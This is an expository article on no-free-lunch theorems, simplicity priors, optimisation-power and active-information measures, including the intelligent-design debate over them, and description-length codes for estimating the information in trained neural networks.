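People often cite the theorems to argue that an expert has to pick a specialised learner for each problem, and Goldblum and colleagues dispute this too. They imagine choosing the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 held-out examples. With probability above 99 per cent, the chosen model's error on those examples is within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. This guarantee holds even if the labels are random, but then all the models would score close to 50 per cent on a two-class task, and choosing between them would not help.

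Denker and colleagues advised against unnecessary generality. In another experiment relevant to that advice, Goldblum and colleagues blended the outputs of a small image network, GoogLeNet, and a larger one, ViT, with a penalty on the larger network's share. On CIFAR-10, a fairly small collection of photographs, GoogLeNet alone scored 93.8 per cent and ViT 72.0. On the much larger ImageNet, GoogLeNet scored 69.8 and ViT 81.1. The blend matched the better network on each, with 93.9 and 81.1 per cent, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0 against GoogLeNet's 75.2. The blend is flexible and also works on small datasets, but only because its designers built in a preference for the smaller network.

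### Betting on simple rules

Lattimore and Hutter also reject the uniform average. Even if people have seen a blue sky for 1,000 years, a uniform distribution over sequences of sky colours makes green as likely as blue tomorrow. They replace it with a version of Solomonoff's distribution, which favours short programs. Under this distribution, some learner has an average error below 50 per cent.

The proof relies on a single labelling, which gives every input a 1. This labelling keeps at least a fixed share of the probability, however many inputs there are. A learner that has seen the labels of all but a few inputs, all of them 1s, therefore gains a little by predicting 1 for the rest. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak".

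Their second result is more useful. The learner now chooses the simplest labelling that agrees with its examples. Suppose there are n inputs, the examples are a random fraction θ of them, and the correct labelling has a complexity of K bits given the inputs. If θ is small, n is large and the inputs are easy to list, the error on the other inputs is at most roughly

2K/(nθ).

With a million inputs, a tenth of them labelled, and a rule of 500 bits, the error is at most about 1 per cent. The full formula includes constants that Lattimore and Hutter estimate at around 100 to 500 bits each, which could roughly double this limit.

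The proof uses a record of which inputs were in the training set. Because the experimenter picked them at random, nobody can compress this record much. The learner is never wrong on a training example, so each mistake reveals an input that was not in the training set. Comparing the correct labelling with the learner's labelling reveals these mistakes, which can be used to shorten the record. Both labellings have short descriptions, so if the learner made many mistakes, the record could be compressed more than is possible.

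The learner needs random examples. Lattimore and Hutter consider the 16 inputs of four binary digits, with the first digit as the correct label. If the learner sees only the eight inputs that start with 0, every label it sees is 0. The simplest rule is then probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. So a preference for simple rules isn't enough without the further assumption that the examples are representative. No program can run this learner exactly, because it depends on a form of Kolmogorov complexity.

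Lattimore and Hutter admit that a preference for simplicity is still a bias, but call it universal because it favours no particular kind of structure. Rathmanner and Hutter argue similarly in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that the learner has to assume the world has some structure, without specifying what type.

### Simple in which language?

How simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it. "Blue every day" and "blue up to today, then green" both fit something that has always been blue so far. The first is shorter in English, but another language could have a single word for the second. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that the past always contains several patterns, and that the principle of extending past patterns doesn't determine which one to extend.

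Changing the language shifts Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. If a translator takes 500 bits in each direction, two languages can disagree about which of two rules is simpler whenever the difference is under 1,000 bits. Any function of three binary inputs takes only 8 bits to write out, so the choice of language can determine which completion of the table counts as simplest. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that the effect can be large for small examples. They expect it to disappear above about 1,000 inputs for a "natural" choice of machine, but they would need a further argument to say which machines are natural.

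*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) generalizes the objection. It grants that the original theorems lose their force under reasonable assumptions about the problems, but argues that the choice of a formal method itself needs justification. The point goes back to David Hume, who argued in the 18th century that experience can't justify the assumption that the future will resemble the past, because any argument from experience already relies on that assumption.

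This objection doesn't justify averaging uniformly over all labellings. The counting argument works in every language, since none has enough short programs to describe more than a tiny fraction of labellings. If data were uniformly random, a compression program written before anyone saw them would almost never make them much smaller. The figures from Goldblum and colleagues are therefore strong evidence that those datasets had structure. Concluding that the next dataset will have similar structure requires reasoning from past cases to a new one, as Hume said.

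A preference for simplicity has another limit, which doesn't depend on uniform averaging. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1963 proof by Hilary Putnam that any program for predicting the next digit of a binary sequence gets every digit of some sequence wrong. Each digit of that sequence is the opposite of what the program predicts from the earlier digits. A second program, only slightly longer than the first, can generate the sequence and so predict it perfectly. A simple predictor therefore fails completely on some simple sequences. Solomonoff induction is exempt only because no program can carry it out.

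### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that every learner that works from data alone needs an inductive bias, but they reject Wolpert's claim that all learners are equivalent. They argue that a uniform distribution over labellings is far from neutral, because using it means assuming that past labels are never evidence about new ones.

A distribution over functions can be uniform in more than one way. One way is to make all 256 three-input functions equally likely. Another is to give each possible number of 1s, from zero to eight, the same probability, and make functions with the same number of 1s equally likely. If the first six labels are all 1, the probability that the next one is 1 is 1/2 under the first distribution and 7/8 under the second, so learning is possible only under the second.

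Wolpert defends weighting all situations equally by arguing that unequal weights could favour one learner just as easily as its rival, and that the average over all possible weightings is uniform. He concludes that anyone who uses a particular learner has to show that the true weights suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting all weightings equally makes the same assumption about weightings that Wolpert made about situations, and that he has not justified it. They defend the weaker claim that for every learner that uses only data, there is a situation where it does badly and another learner does well. This claim follows from the theorems and does not require assigning probabilities to situations.

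They also point out that many standard methods take a second input besides the data. They call this input a model, and it may be a set of candidate rules or a prior distribution over them. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, takes a set of rules and picks the one with the fewest errors on the training examples. Given 1,000 rules and 10,000 independent examples, a standard bound guarantees with 99 per cent probability that the chosen rule's true error is within 5 percentage points of the best in the set, but there is no such guarantee for picking the rule with the most errors.

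The guarantee holds for any labelling, including a random one, where all the rules would probably be about equally bad. It gives a reason to use the method with any set of rules, but no reason to think that the set contains a good rule. People have to defend their choice of rules from their beliefs about the particular problem, which rest on further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't claim to have ended this regress.

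Wolpert's position is narrower than the slogan that all algorithms are equal. In his 1996 paper, he says he is making no such claim about performance in practice, and is dealing only with what one can formally verify without assumptions about the target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find an even more modest claim in his 1992 work, that pure reasoning can't establish how to generalise because nobody can rule out a structureless universe in advance. That claim survives their criticism. They cite him as still maintaining, in 2021, that cross-validation (choosing the method that does best on held-out examples) has no more justification than choosing the method that does worst. They argue that this is misleading, because cross-validation has a justification relative to the models it chooses between.

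Large neural networks don't fit this view neatly. The architecture limits which functions a network can compute, but Goldblum and colleagues note that an image network can fit randomly labelled photographs, so this limit hardly narrows the choice. On this view, success must then depend mostly on a preference among those functions, which engineers rarely specify explicitly.

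## The view that optimisation adds information, measured by the rarity of its result

A network with random weights almost never recognises handwritten digits, and a trained one usually does. On this view, training has added information, and the amount depends on how rarely a random choice would have done as well. If a fraction p of the possible results are at least as good as the one found, the search has supplied

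log₂ (1/p) bits

of selection. A result in the best thousandth counts as about 10 bits and one in the best millionth as about 20. The formula takes no account of whether the success came from the data, the designers' assumptions or luck.

### Optimisation power, functional information and active information

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls this quantity the optimisation power of a mind, or of any other process that steers towards some outcomes over others. Calculating it requires a ranking of the outcomes and a rule for how much each one counts. In a finite list, they can all count equally. In the three-input example, suppose the odd-number rule is correct and we rank functions by how many of the eight rows they get right. Of the 256 functions, one gets all eight right, 9 get at least seven and 37 get at least six. A learner that gets eight, seven or six rows right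 has therefore exerted 8, 4.8 or 2.8 bits of optimisation power.

In 2003 Jack Szostak proposed a version of this measure for molecules, called functional information, which he, Robert Hazen and colleagues developed in 2007. It is log₂ (1/F), where F is the fraction of possible configurations that perform a given function at least as well as the one in question. For example, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible RNA strands of 20 letters. If 1,000 of them bind some molecule at least as tightly as a given strand does, that strand has about 30 bits of functional information for binding it. The same strand might have almost none for cutting a different molecule, so the measure is defined only relative to a particular function.

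Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, measure how good a search is instead of how good one result is. They define active information as log₂ (q/p), where q is the search's probability of success and p is a blind search's. Their example is a lock with five wheels of ten digits each. Eight different guesses open it with a probability of 8 in 100,000. Someone told that all the digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to consider, so if the tip is true, eight guesses succeed with a probability of 8 in 3,125. That is 32 times as high, which gives 5 bits of active information. If the tip is false, the guesses always fail and the active information is minus infinity.

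In the three-input example, a blind search picks each of the 256 functions with equal probability, so p is 1/256. A learner that guesses among the four functions that fit the six labels has q = 1/4, which gives 6 bits of active information. If its inductive bias makes it always pick the right one of the four, q is 1 and the active information is 8 bits. If the bias makes it always pick a wrong one, the active information is minus infinity, even if that function is right on seven of the eight rows. Optimisation power is still positive for such near misses. The guessing learner averages about 5.1 bits of it, because it gets eight rows right a quarter of the time, seven half the time and six a quarter of the time.

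These figures are consistent with the view that training adds nothing to its inputs, since all the bits can come from the labels and the bias. Dembski and Marks deny that a search creates information, and credit the information to the programmer who built knowledge of the problem into the search. Yudkowsky notes that the accounting depends on whose effort one counts. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue wrote the program once, but the program had to find good moves afresh in every game. Unlike mutual information, these measures give a figure for a single fixed task.

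### The search for a search

A good search might be hard to find. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, treat choosing a search as a second search, over all possible searches. They represent each search by a list of probabilities, one for each possible result, and assume that all lists are equally likely. By symmetry, the average list gives every result the same probability, so a randomly drawn search has, on average, the same probability of success as a blind one, p. At most a fraction p/q of searches can succeed with a probability of q or more, since otherwise the average would be above p. Finding one by blind drawing therefore takes at least log₂ (q/p) bits, which is as much as the search saves.

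When only one of K results counts as a success, they calculate that the fraction is exactly (1 − q)ᴷ⁻¹. For the 256 functions and q = 1/4, this is about 1 in 10³², so it takes 106 bits to find a search that saves 6. With q = 1/2, it takes 255 bits to find one that saves 7, and the number of bits needed to find the search rises without limit as q approaches 1.

These large bit counts come from the assumption about which searches are equally likely. Suppose instead that the equally likely searches are the 256 that each return one fixed function. One of them is always right, and picking it takes 8 bits, exactly as many as it saves. With seven inputs, the discrepancy is much larger. According to the formula, picking a search with a one in four chance of finding the right function takes about 10³⁸ bits, yet a short program containing the function's 128-bit table would find it every time. The weaker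 claim, that finding a good search takes at least as many bits as it saves, holds under both assumptions because both treat all results alike.

Montañez, who had earlier published with Dembski and Marks, fixes the algorithm and varies the problem in *The Famine of Forte* (2016). Each problem pairs a target with a source of information about it, such as a training set, and Montañez counts every possible pairing. At most a fraction p/q of these problems give the algorithm an average success probability of q or more per try. Equivalently, at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of them give it b or more bits of active information.

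In the three-input example, the unfavourable problems are the ones with false labels. Six rows can be labelled in 64 ways, and there are 256 possible targets, which makes 16,384 pairings. The labels agree with the target in only 256 of these, or one in 64. A learner that guesses among the four functions that fit the labels succeeds a quarter of the time on those problems and never on the rest. Montañez's limit, p/q, is also one in 64.

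Montañez argues that his result answers a common complaint about no-free-lunch theorems, because favourable problems are a small minority of possible problems whatever the distribution of real ones. But that small minority can make up most of the problems people meet, or all of them if the labels are always correct. He accepts that an algorithm gains on average only if the real distribution favours problems that suit it.

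A second theorem in the same paper allows for a connection between the information and the target:

q ≤ (I(T;F) + D + 1) / log₂ (1/p).

Here T is the target and F is the source of information. D is the KL divergence of the actual distribution of targets from a uniform one, so it is large when a few targets are much more likely than the others. Six correct labels contain 6 bits about the target, and D is zero if all 256 functions are equally likely, so q can be at most 7/8. For the guessing learner, q is only 1/4, so the limit is loose here. It still relates success to how much information the data contain about the task, much as the data processing inequality does.

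### Intelligent design and its critics

Dembski uses his work on active information to argue for intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of a designer and that unguided evolution can't account for them. Biologists overwhelmingly reject this claim. Dembski announced his 2009 paper with Marks in a post called *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (2009). *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID ... or something else (part 2)* (2009) quotes him as saying that the research points "indirectly, to a designer". The notes to the ID The Future podcast episode *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (2026) describe conservation of information as a pillar of intelligent design. The definition log₂ (q/p) doesn't depend on the claim of a designer, so people who reject intelligent design can still use it.

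In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, Dembski treated evolution as a search for DNA sequences with high fitness, meaning that the organism survives and reproduces well. If every assignment of fitnesses to sequences is equally likely, this search does no better than a blind one. Dembski concluded that if the fitnesses follow a pattern that helps evolution, a designer must have had a part in setting up that pattern.

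The mathematician Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, rejects both steps. If all assignments were equally likely, knowing the fitness of one sequence would not help predict the fitness of similar ones. Changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as harmful as replacing the entire genome with random letters, and at the human mutation rate everyone would be dead. In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. Häggström thinks no designer is needed to explain this, because similar causes often have similar effects and there was no reason to expect the laws of nature to produce a uniform distribution.

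Dembski and Marks later wrote a version of the search-for-a-search argument with Winston Ewert. In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) reply that most of the searches this version treats as equally likely ignore fitness, and that some even seek out low fitness. Any process that moves towards higher fitness is already in a tiny and unusually successful minority.

To show this, they imagine a creature with a DNA sequence of 1,000 letters. Each sequence has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, and in each generation the creature moves to the fittest neighbour if that neighbour is fitter than its current sequence. If the creature starts at a random sequence, one move makes it about 3,001 times as likely to be at the fittest sequence, because it can get there from any of that sequence's neighbours. This amounts to 11.6 bits of active information, however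 the fitnesses are arranged. In English's simulations with completely random fitnesses, the creature typically ended at a sequence fitter than 99.98 per cent of all sequences.

A smooth arrangement helps far more. In the best case, the surface has only one peak, and about 10¹⁰⁷ starting sequences lead to it within 49 moves, which is worth about 356 bits. A blind search would need 2,000 bits, so even this creature would almost certainly fail in 49 moves. On the smoothest surfaces, however, a thousand moves would be enough from any starting point. Felsenstein and English attribute the smoothness of real fitness surfaces to ordinary physics, in which long-range interactions are weak.

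*Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) quotes Ewert's reply. He agrees that physics makes fitnesses somewhat smoother and so supplies some active information, but he doubts it is enough to account for biology. He admits he has no proof of this, and says Felsenstein has not demonstrated the opposite. He also says that in existing computer models of evolution, the smoothness comes from purpose, not from physics. His position is much weaker than the original argument, which required every pattern that helps evolution to come from a designer.

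*Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) also quotes Ewert's argument that some processes are biased towards producing birds, but many others are biased towards other configurations of matter. The question then becomes why the laws of physics favour birds, which Felsenstein and English call a question for cosmologists. Calculating how rare such laws are would require a probability distribution over possible laws, and we cannot determine that distribution by observing a single universe.

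In *Responding to Dr. Ewert* (2015), English asks how anyone could measure active information in evolution itself, rather than in a model of it. A search in Ewert's sense has a rule for when to stop and returns a result, but evolution has no such rule and returns nothing. Evolution also has no fixed target, since a species can thrive without ever reaching the fittest possible sequence. Neither problem arises for a trained network, because the training program stops after a set number of steps and the designers choose the objective beforehand.

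### How much one round of selection can add

Suppose half of each generation survives and all survivors have the same number of offspring. Even if every carrier of a gene variant survives, the variant's share of the population can at most double. Selection therefore adds at most 1 bit per generation, and a variant that starts in one individual out of 1,024 needs at least 10 generations to spread to everyone. If a fraction s survives, the limit is log₂(1/s) bits per generation. The geneticist Motoo Kimura made a related argument in 1961 to estimate how quickly natural selection could add information to genomes.

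Sex raises the limit because it can combine good genes from different parents, as the physicist David MacKay showed in a 2003 textbook. Suppose a genome has 10,000 sites, each either right or wrong, and three-quarters of them are right on average in a well-mixed population. The number of right sites then has a standard deviation of about 43. If the better half of the population survives, the survivors average about 35 more right sites than the whole population did. At that level, each additional right site makes a genome about three times rarer, so the gain is roughly 55 bits. Mixing the survivors' genes restores much of the variation, and the next generation can make a similar gain. In MacKay's model, the gain per generation grows with the square root of the number of sites.

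Both calculations concern methods that only keep or discard whole candidates. Dembski and Marks analyse one such method, which flips a random bit of a 131-bit string and keeps the change if it brings the string closer to the target. Starting with every bit wrong, it takes about 715 flips on average to reach the target, gaining 0.18 bits per flip. They also analyse a game in which a player guesses a phrase of 28 characters, each a letter or a space, and learns after every guess which positions are right. Guessing all As, then all Bs and so on identifies the phrase in at most 26 guesses. The phrase takes 133 bits to specify, so the player gains about 5 bits per guess. The rate is higher because each guess produces 28 right-or-wrong results instead of one.

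Gradient descent gets even richer feedback, because the gradient contains a separate number for every weight. Limits on keep-or-discard selection are therefore a poor guide to how much information a training step can add.

### Choosing the reference distribution

All these figures depend on the reference distribution. In the three-input example, if the reference is the four functions that fit the labels instead of all 256, the guessing learner has no active information and the learner with the right bias has 2 bits. Dembski and Marks use a uniform distribution but acknowledge that other baselines are possible. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action.

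The choice of reference can change the measured information from 1 bit to 1,000. For example, a panel might have 1,000 lights and two buttons, one that turns all the lights on and one that turns them all off. Someone who knows which button is which can always light the whole panel. That result is worth 1,000 bits if the reference is setting each light at random, but 1 bit if the reference is pressing a button at random. dr s (2023) similarly argues in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* that one bit of observation can allow arbitrarily many bits of optimisation. A set of weights can also be extremely rare among random ones even though a short program and a small dataset always produce it.

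Continuous weights add another complication, because probability can be spread evenly over a range in more than one way. Suppose a setting can lie anywhere between 0.0001 and 1 and works well between 0.001 and 0.01. If the reference distribution is uniform over the values themselves, the good range has a probability of 0.9 per cent, and hitting it counts as 6.8 bits. If it is uniform over their logarithms, the good range has a probability of a quarter, and hitting it counts as 2 bits. When the setting can be any real number, no uniform distribution exists. For a network, one option is the distribution from which the training program draws its starting weights. This describes where the search begins, but the designers chose that distribution too.

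### Targets, failed attempts and usefulness

Almost any result looks rare if someone picks the target afterwards. Every sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so anyone could claim after the fact that the exact sequence was the goal and count 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky suggests a remedy based on message length, which requires that describing the goal shorten the whole description of what happens. An arbitrary sequence takes 30 bits to name, so naming it as the goal saves nothing, whereas "all heads" takes only a few bits. Researchers face the same problem when they probe a finished network for abilities and then ask how unlikely those abilities were. If they ran 1,000 tests and report only the most striking result, they should deduct up to about 10 bits.

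A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects that the formula also leaves out how many attempts failed. Someone who draws a million random networks and keeps the best gets about 20 bits, and so does someone whose first training run produces an equally good network. *Intelligent Design explained* (2006) quotes English's calculation that 916 random draws have a 99.99 per cent chance of including something better than 99 per cent of the possibilities, however many possibilities there are. Such a result scores at least 6.6 bits, even though the search used no knowledge of the problem.

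Dembski and Marks count repeated attempts as active information. When success is rare, Q tries add about log₂ Q bits, so 1,024 blind guesses add about 10 bits. This is hard to reconcile with their description of active information as knowledge about the problem. The lock example avoids this difficulty by allowing eight guesses both with and without the tip.

In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one contributor replies that Yudkowsky's measure already includes resources used, such as computing time. That may be right for a system that has to act by a deadline, because searching leaves it less time to act. But a file of weights contains no record of how many failed runs came before it.

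A rare result can also be useless. A network that memorises 1,000 random yes-or-no labels scores 1,000 bits on this measure, but they don't help it predict new labels. Felsenstein and English note that the target in the search-for-a-search argument can be any set of DNA sequences, including sequences with unusually low fitness. Rarity measures success at whatever objective someone chose, so it can distinguish learning from memorising only if that objective includes cases outside the training set.

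## The view that a model's information is the length of its shortest description

On this view, the information in a trained model is the length of the shortest message that would let a receiver rebuild it. The measure doesn't need a target or a ranking of results, but it depends on what the receiver already has. Researchers usually assume the receiver has the training program and the starting weights but not all of the data.

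Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers design codes that give upper bounds on it. Some of a code's bits can go to things that have little to do with learning, such as the number of weights or the randomness of the data, and better codes waste fewer bits this way.

### Sending the weights

The simplest code sends every weight at full precision. Rounding the weights shortens the message. If the sender and receiver agree in advance how common each rounded value is, a value with probability p takes log₂ (1/p) bits. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), pointed out that if the agreed distribution is a bell curve centred on zero, the number of bits needed for a weight grows with its square. This gave a rationale for weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that engineers already used to reduce overfitting.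 But the code sends every weight at the same precision, even where a rough value would do.

Hinton and van Camp's solution was to add noise to the weights. Training adjusts both an average value and a noise level for each weight. A noisier weight takes fewer bits to send, but it makes the network's outputs less accurate, so the sender needs more bits to correct them. Training minimises the total number of bits needed for the weights and the corrections.

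To send a noisy weight, the sender uses random bits to pick a precise value from the weight's distribution, Q, and encodes this value with a distribution, P, that both sides agreed on beforehand. The receiver already has the inputs, so once he has the weights and the corrections to the outputs, he knows the whole training set. He can then run the same training program to find Q and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could be part of another message that the sender wanted to send anyway, so they don't count towards the length of the weight's description, which is then KL(Q‖P) bits on average. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this "bits-back" argument to work by Wallace in 1990.

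For example, suppose P is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training ends with a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Sending a value of the weight to the nearest thousandth takes 11.3 bits on average. The receiver recovers 8.7 of them, so describing the weight takes a net 2.6 bits. Sending the value to the nearest millionth adds about 10 bits to both the amount sent and the amount recovered, so the net length stays the same. Training sets the noise level here by balancing two penalties, whereas noise added afterwards could make the mutual information between data and weights almost any size.

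Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, trained a network in this way on handwritten digits. The weights took up about half of the total description when the labels were correct. When the labels were random, the weights' share of the description fell to zero, and the total was no shorter than the labels themselves.

### Sending the data instead

A sender can also avoid sending any weights. In a prequential code, the sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the model's predictions. The receiver decodes the batch, both sides train their copies on it, and the sender encodes the second batch with the updated model. When the data run out, the receiver has the data and also the trained model. The length of the message is

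L_preq = Σ log₂ (1/Pₜ(Xₜ)),

where Xₜ is batch number t and Pₜ is the model just before it trains on that batch. This is simply the training loss, in bits, added up over the whole run.

Suppose a language model trains on four batches of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Just before it trains on each batch, its loss on that batch is 8, 5, 4 and 3.5 bits per token, respectively. The message encoding all four batches then takes 8,000 + 5,000 + 4,000 + 3,500 = 20,500 bits, however many weights the model has. A different training program would give a different total for the same tokens, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the total as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm.

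Blier and Ollivier compared codes for the labels of the handwritten digits and of 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, assuming the receiver already has the images. The lengths below are in thousands of bits.

| Code | Digits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
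| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Few adjustable numbers | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Noisy weights | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The figures marked "over" leave out the bits needed to encode the labels once the model is known. The fourth row comes from networks in which training could change the weights only within a small, randomly chosen part of the space of weights. For the digits, 290 adjustable numbers were enough for 90 per cent accuracy, and at 32 bits each they take 9,280 bits.

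The prequential code was the shortest by a wide margin, even though training with noisy weights explicitly minimises the length of its own code. Blier and Ollivier could not explain why noisy weights gave such a long code. They suggest that the training may find a poor minimum, or that independent noise on each weight may be too crude.

The prequential code is short only if the model predicts new data well throughout training, including at the start. A large network can overfit its first few examples and predict the next ones worse than chance. One of the CIFAR-10 networks took 1,000 examples to start saving bits and 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it had used early on. Switching between models during training reduces this early excess.

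A more basic problem is that the code has to reproduce every detail of the data. Qiu and colleagues split its expected length into two parts:

E[L_preq] = Σ H(Xₜ) + Σ E[KL(P*‖Pₜ)],

where P* is the true distribution of the data. If the true entropy in the example is 3 bits per token, 12,000 of the 20,500 bits describe randomness that no model could predict. The other 8,500 come from the model's imperfect predictions. Training on another million tokens at 3.5 bits each would add 3.5 million bits to the message, even if the model learned nothing from them.

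### Subtracting the cost of the data

Blier and Ollivier suggested estimating the information in the model by subtracting what the same data would cost under the final model:

L_heuristic = Σ log₂ (1/Pₜ(Xₜ)) − Σ log₂ (1/P_final(Xₜ)).

If the final model has a loss of 3.5 bits per token on the four batches, encoding them with the model takes 14,000 bits. Subtracting this from the total of 20,500 bits leaves 6,500 bits for the model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) presents this as the area under the training loss curve and above the final loss.

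The heuristic is easy to calculate from a training log. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, used it to estimate how the information in language models grows with size. The loss of a model with N weights after k tokens is roughly E + A/N^α + B/k^β, where the other letters are constants that researchers fit to measurements. The area above the final loss after D tokens is then about

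B × β/(1 − β) × D^(1 − β).

With their value of 0.37 for β, ten times as much data puts only about 4.3 times as much information in the model. They also applied the heuristic to training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. When the data grew in proportion to the model, the estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. For models of this size, the estimate was more than the number of bits needed to send each weight at 4 bits. If the trends continue, it will be less for models above 20 to 30 billion weights.

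The heuristic is not the length of any code for the model. All 20,500 bits of the message encode tokens, and the receiver couldn't rebuild the model from any 6,500-bit block of them. Without the other 14,000 bits, the receiver couldn't decode the batches it needs to train on.

The heuristic isn't an upper bound on the model's complexity either. Up to small terms, K(model) equals K(data and model) − K(data | model). The prequential message gives an upper bound on the first term. The final model's loss also gives an upper bound on the second term, but an upper bound on the difference requires a lower bound on that term.

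The error could be large. Someone with the exact weights and unlimited time could train the model on every possible sequence of 4,000 tokens to find which ones produce those weights. If only one does, the weights determine the data, and K(data | model) is close to zero instead of 14,000 bits. If it is also true that no program shorter than about 20,500 bits can describe the data, the exact weights must have a complexity of about 20,500 bits, three times the heuristic's estimate. Many of those bits might make no practical difference to the model's predictions.

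Yang and colleagues give a condition under which the heuristic does bound a description length, on average. They consider labelled data and a code that gives short names to weights that the training program often produces. If training is deterministic, Bayes' rule gives

log₂ (1/P(weights)) = log₂ (1/P(labels)) − log₂ (1/P(labels | weights)),

where every probability also depends on the inputs. On average, the first term on the right is at most the prequential length, because no code beats the true distribution. Their condition is that the final model gives the training labels at least as high a probability as P(labels | weights). The second term is then at least as large as the cost of the labels under the final model, so the average length of the name is no more than the average of the heuristic.

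The condition fails if the weights identify the labels but the model doesn't predict them with near certainty, much as in the example above. It also fails for models that fit their training data badly. In tests on 99 image networks, three such models had a negative value for the heuristic, which can't be a bound on a length. Yang and colleagues say nobody can check the condition directly for real networks. Building the code would also require knowing the true probabilities of the labels.

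The heuristic did predict overfitting well. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the gap between training and test error was 0.92, compared with 0.08 for an estimate of the mutual information between data and weights. The high correlation shows that the heuristic ranks networks usefully, but not that its estimates are accurate, because the correlation would be the same if every estimate were ten times too large.

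### Letting the student generate the data

Qiu and colleagues' requential code, published in July 2026, avoids encoding the randomness in the data. It uses two models, a student that the receiver will rebuild and a teacher that only the sender has. The teacher usually trains on real data alongside the student.

The sender and receiver start with identical copies of the student, the same update rule and the same random seed. At each step, both use the student and the seed to generate the same numbered list of candidate batches. The sender uses the teacher to choose a batch, with a rule that makes the chosen batch distributed like a fresh sample from the teacher. The sender transmits only the batch's number, and the receiver finds that batch in its own list. Both then train their students on the batch and use the updated students to generate the next list.

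Sending the number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits. For example, suppose the student produces eight symbols equally often and the teacher produces only two of them, also equally often. The sender goes down the student's list to the first symbol that the teacher could have produced. On average this is the fourth one, so sending its number takes about log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is also the KL divergence. Encoding a particular symbol with the student's probabilities would take 3 bits. If the teacher also produced all eight equally often, the sender would always choose the first symbol on the list, and the receiver would learn nothing from its number.

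In general, the sender can accept each candidate with a probability proportional to the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's. More efficient rules keep the expected length of each message to at most

KL + 2 log₂ (1 + KL) + 5.21 bits,

where the extra terms allow for imperfect selection and tell the receiver where each number ends.

Suppose that in the four-batch example the teacher and student differ by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 bits per token. The KL terms add up to 950 bits, and the extra terms add at most 80. The receiver can therefore rebuild the student from about 1,030 bits, while the prequential code takes 20,500. The receiver doesn't get the original data, but a model trained on similar data may be just as good.

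Encoding a large model this way would take far too long, because the sender has to go through roughly 2 to the power KL candidates at each step, which is about 10¹⁵⁰ for the first batch in the example. Splitting a batch into smaller blocks speeds this up but makes the message longer. Decoding would take about as long as an ordinary training run. Qiu and colleagues measure the message's length without encoding anything. They draw the student's training data directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times as much computing as ordinary training.

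The reported figure is an upper limit on the expected length of the message, so an actual message could be longer by chance. For one model with 100 million weights, Qiu and colleagues estimate with 99 per cent confidence that chance would add less than 1 per cent.

The choice of teacher affects the description length. A teacher far ahead of the student makes every message long, but the student learns little from one that is barely ahead. Qiu and colleagues give the teacher the same architecture and starting weights as the student. They average the teacher's recent weights to remove noise, which would lengthen the messages if the student had to copy it. They also periodically reset the teacher to a copy of the student, then pause the student and train the teacher on real data until it regains its previous loss. The teacher is then usually closer to the student than it was before the reset.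 The pause adds nothing to the description length, because the student receives no data during it.

### Fewer bits for larger models

Qiu and colleagues tested the code on models with about 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens. The three datasets were web text split into characters, web text split into words and parts of words, and small greyscale images with one token per pixel. The code used between 10 and 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code.

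Storing 100 million weights takes 3.2 billion bits at full precision, or 400 million at 4 bits each. The prequential code was longer than 3.2 billion bits, so sending the weights unchanged would have taken fewer bits. The requential code was shorter than 400 million bits on all three datasets, with a clear margin on the character text and the images, and it was also well below the prequential heuristic. Finzi and colleagues' 2026 work on epiplexity likewise reports that the heuristic is typically larger than the requential length, though the two correlate well.

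The rate of about 1 bit per weight applies to language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best ratio for a given amount of computing. The rate falls as models get larger, so the total number of bits rises more slowly than the number of weights.

More surprisingly, Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. They trained models with 1.7 million to 247 million weights on the character text and the images, and models with up to a billion weights on the other web text. They then measured how many bits each model needed to reach the final loss of the smallest one. The largest needed far less than 1 bit per weight.

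Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss after fewer steps and therefore fewer messages. This doesn't shorten a code that sends the weights.

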